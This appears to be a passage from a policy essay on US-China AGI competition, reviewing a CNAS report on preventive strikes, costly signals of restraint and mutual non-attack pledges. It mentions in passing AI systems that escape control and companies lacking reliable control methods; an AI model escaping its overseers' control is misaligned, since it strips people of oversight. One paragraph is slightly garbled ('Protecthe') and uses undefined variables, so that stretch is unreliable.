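CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. Its summary recommends an exercise on how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but does not mention strikes. In the full report, Stokes asks the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. He calls kinetic attacks the "final option" in a passage that TechRadar quotes. At an online event on September 3, he added that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

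The report recommended studying strikes, and in his remarks a week later he called for the intelligence work to begin. He did not recommend carrying out a strike in either the report or the remarks.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes another passage, about how a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leading state's AGI. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the passage would also describe Chinese sabotage of an American system. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a later, AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, omits the exercise and presents the strikes as a proposal.

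The reactions were mostly hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that attacking data centers because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers if it distrusted what the United States would do with AGI. The Chinese newspaper Global Times compared the idea to terrorism. It also suggested that the report's ideas could become official policy, stressing that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later ran Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.

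There is still a good case for studying a strike before a crisis. Careful study of an attack on China's nuclear program helped persuade the American government to hold back in 1964. A president who first considered a strike during a crisis would have less time for such study.

But the exercise could be dangerous if Chinese leaders took it as evidence of American intentions. Global Times treated a think tank's scenario almost as a policy in preparation, and a government exercise would be much stronger evidence. Planning can also give leaders a detailed option they would not otherwise have. The government could reduce both dangers by studying the alternatives just as thoroughly, including what the United States would do if China got AGI and nobody attacked.

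Stokes's scenario covers only the case in which China pulls ahead through a surprise breakthrough. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the exercise should also include the case in which the United States has AGI and its officials are tempted to stop China from following.

### Making the winner's promises believable

If fear of losing drives a state to attack, a likely winner can protect itself by making defeat less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and O. E. Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a strong rival would be extremely costly for the United States even if it won. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States at several points designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance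 stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

Their measures range from simple promises to technologies that do not yet exist:

- Diplomacy, such as a public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty.
- Changes to AI systems. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how they want it to behave, or use hardware that keeps AI from having certain capabilities.
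- Changes inside the government, including its choice of personnel, its internal rules for using AI, its most secret programs and its war powers.
- Speculative mechanisms, which include escrow, "active shields" and systems that degrade automatically.

Most of these measures work by penalizing a government for breaking a promise or by revealing something about that government. Patell and Guest call them costly signals and distinguish four kinds. A state can accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, bear a cost at the outset, bear costs over time, or bear a cost that its later behavior can reduce. A few measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would instead make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its rivals.

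Any costly signal has to overcome what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose that breaking a promise would do the United States 10 units of harm through lost trust, but that dominating its rivals would bring it 100 units of benefit. A government that wanted dominance would make the promise and break it once it was strong enough. A government that didn't want dominance would make the same promise, so Chinese leaders couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

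The usual penalties for breaking a promise might also disappear once the United States had won. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments punish dishonesty by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that could dominate them would no longer need their cooperation. Even a very large financial penalty could become trivial if AI produced enormous economic growth.

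The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. A president who sincerely promised restraint will eventually leave office, and might change their mind before then on discovering how much power AGI had given them. This also weakens measures inside the government, since a new president could replace the personnel and rewrite the rules. A clause in a model's specification has a similar weakness, because the government could ask a company to train another model without it.

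A numerical example shows how much a signal of American restraint might reassure China. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that the American government is aggressive, meaning that it wants to dominate them. The United States then adopts a costly measure that a restrained government would certainly adopt and an aggressive one would adopt only half the time. The Chinese estimate should fall to about 18 percent. But suppose a restrained government also has a 20 percent chance of becoming aggressive by the time it has a decisive strategic advantage. The chance that China would face an aggressive government at that point is about 34 percent with the measure and 44 percent without it.

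Suppose China would attack if it put its chance of being trampled above 10 percent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the measure cuts that chance from 44 to 34 percent, and China still attacks. But if it sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, the measure cuts the risk from 11 percent to about 8.5 percent, which prevents an attack.

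Patell and Guest make the same point in general terms. Restraint probably would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would dominate and be hostile, but real governments are likely to be unsure of both. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise of restraint has to hold only until then.

Companies, not the government, are building the most advanced AI, but Patell and Guest argue that the government could buy what these companies develop, and that rivals might assume the companies and the government have close ties anyway. Chinese military researchers saw the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as evidence of American state power, although a private company had built it.

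Two other gaps would be hard to fill with restraint. Patell and Guest focus on threats to a country's survival, but China might fight over less. If the United States pledged to leave the Chinese state intact, Beijing still would not know what Washington would do about Taiwan. A promise about American intentions also cannot reassure a government that fears the AI itself. If Chinese leaders share the concerns in the Qiushi essay, they will want evidence that American companies can control their systems, but the companies do not yet have reliable methods for doing so.

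### Promises not to attack

Mazarr proposes a different promise, a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. This would be easier to test than a promise about what the winner will do, since both sides would have to keep it every day from the start. A breach would also be easier to punish, because the victim would still have its armed forces and nuclear weapons.

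If the leader is more likely to attack, its pledge would be the more valuable of the two. A trailing state could then expect to keep developing AI without being bombed for getting close. But the leader would find the pledge hardest to keep when its monopoly was about to end, so this pledge has the same commitment problem.

Mazarr doesn't expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He would combine them with better intelligence about Chinese AI, continued American investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a broad effort to make society resilient. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium. The resilience measures would help against China and also against terrorists and AI systems that escape control, threats he thinks are more likely to appear soon than a sudden bid for dominance.

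He also has a practical argument against relying on threats. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If so, governments would give up very little by pledging not to try, which may make them more willing to sign. Such a pledge would also reassure the other side less, though it could still rule out smaller attacks that might start a war.

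The investment part of Mazarr's strategy seems harder to combine with the rest. The United States would spend heavily to avoid falling behind, and China would have the same reason to do so. Each might see the other's spending as an attempt to get ahead. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven enough that neither side panics. The strategy would be much harder to maintain if one country's progress suddenly accelerated.

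### Protection that frightens the rival

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy avoids most of the problems with promises because it does not require anyone to believe an American one. The United States would prepare to avoid disaster however the race went, rather than try to win it or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

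They would also make the United States less likely to attack. A government that expected to remain independent if China took the lead would have a smaller L and could wait more safely. American resilience would also lower d for China.

Protecthe American program could backfire by increasing Chinese fears. Suppose China puts L at 100, an attack would cut its chance of losing by 20 percentage points, and the attack would cost 15. China attacks because the expected gain of 20 exceeds the cost. If American resilience halves that reduction, the gain falls to 10 and China holds back. But if the protected program also looks more threatening, L will rise, and China will attack once it passes 150.

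Spare servers and faster repairs seem unlikely to cause a rise that large, since they mostly help the United States recover. Mazarr's suggestion to hide and disperse parts of the AI industry is more worrying. It would make an attack harder, but China might reasonably wonder what the hidden data centers were for. Mazarr also wants the United States to offer transparency, and it cannot easily be open about data centers it is trying to hide.

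The sharpest conflict is over defenses against AI-enabled weapons. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would threaten nobody, but a missile defense good enough to stop new AI-designed missiles might also stop China's existing ones. That would weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability. Even if American planners considered the system purely defensive, Chinese planners could see it as the last thing the United States needed before it could attack safely.

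Building resilience takes years, and a rival considering an attack would know that the attack would be less effective every year it waited, so it might strike early. The United States could reduce this temptation by starting long before AGI looks close, when few leaders would consider a war over it, and by beginning with measures that do not hide anything.

The United States could also leave China's nuclear deterrent alone. Promises by the winner of the AI race are hard to believe mainly because nobody could punish the winner for breaking them. As long as China could still destroy American cities, it would not have to rely on an American promise to respect its survival, and losing the race would be much less frightening.
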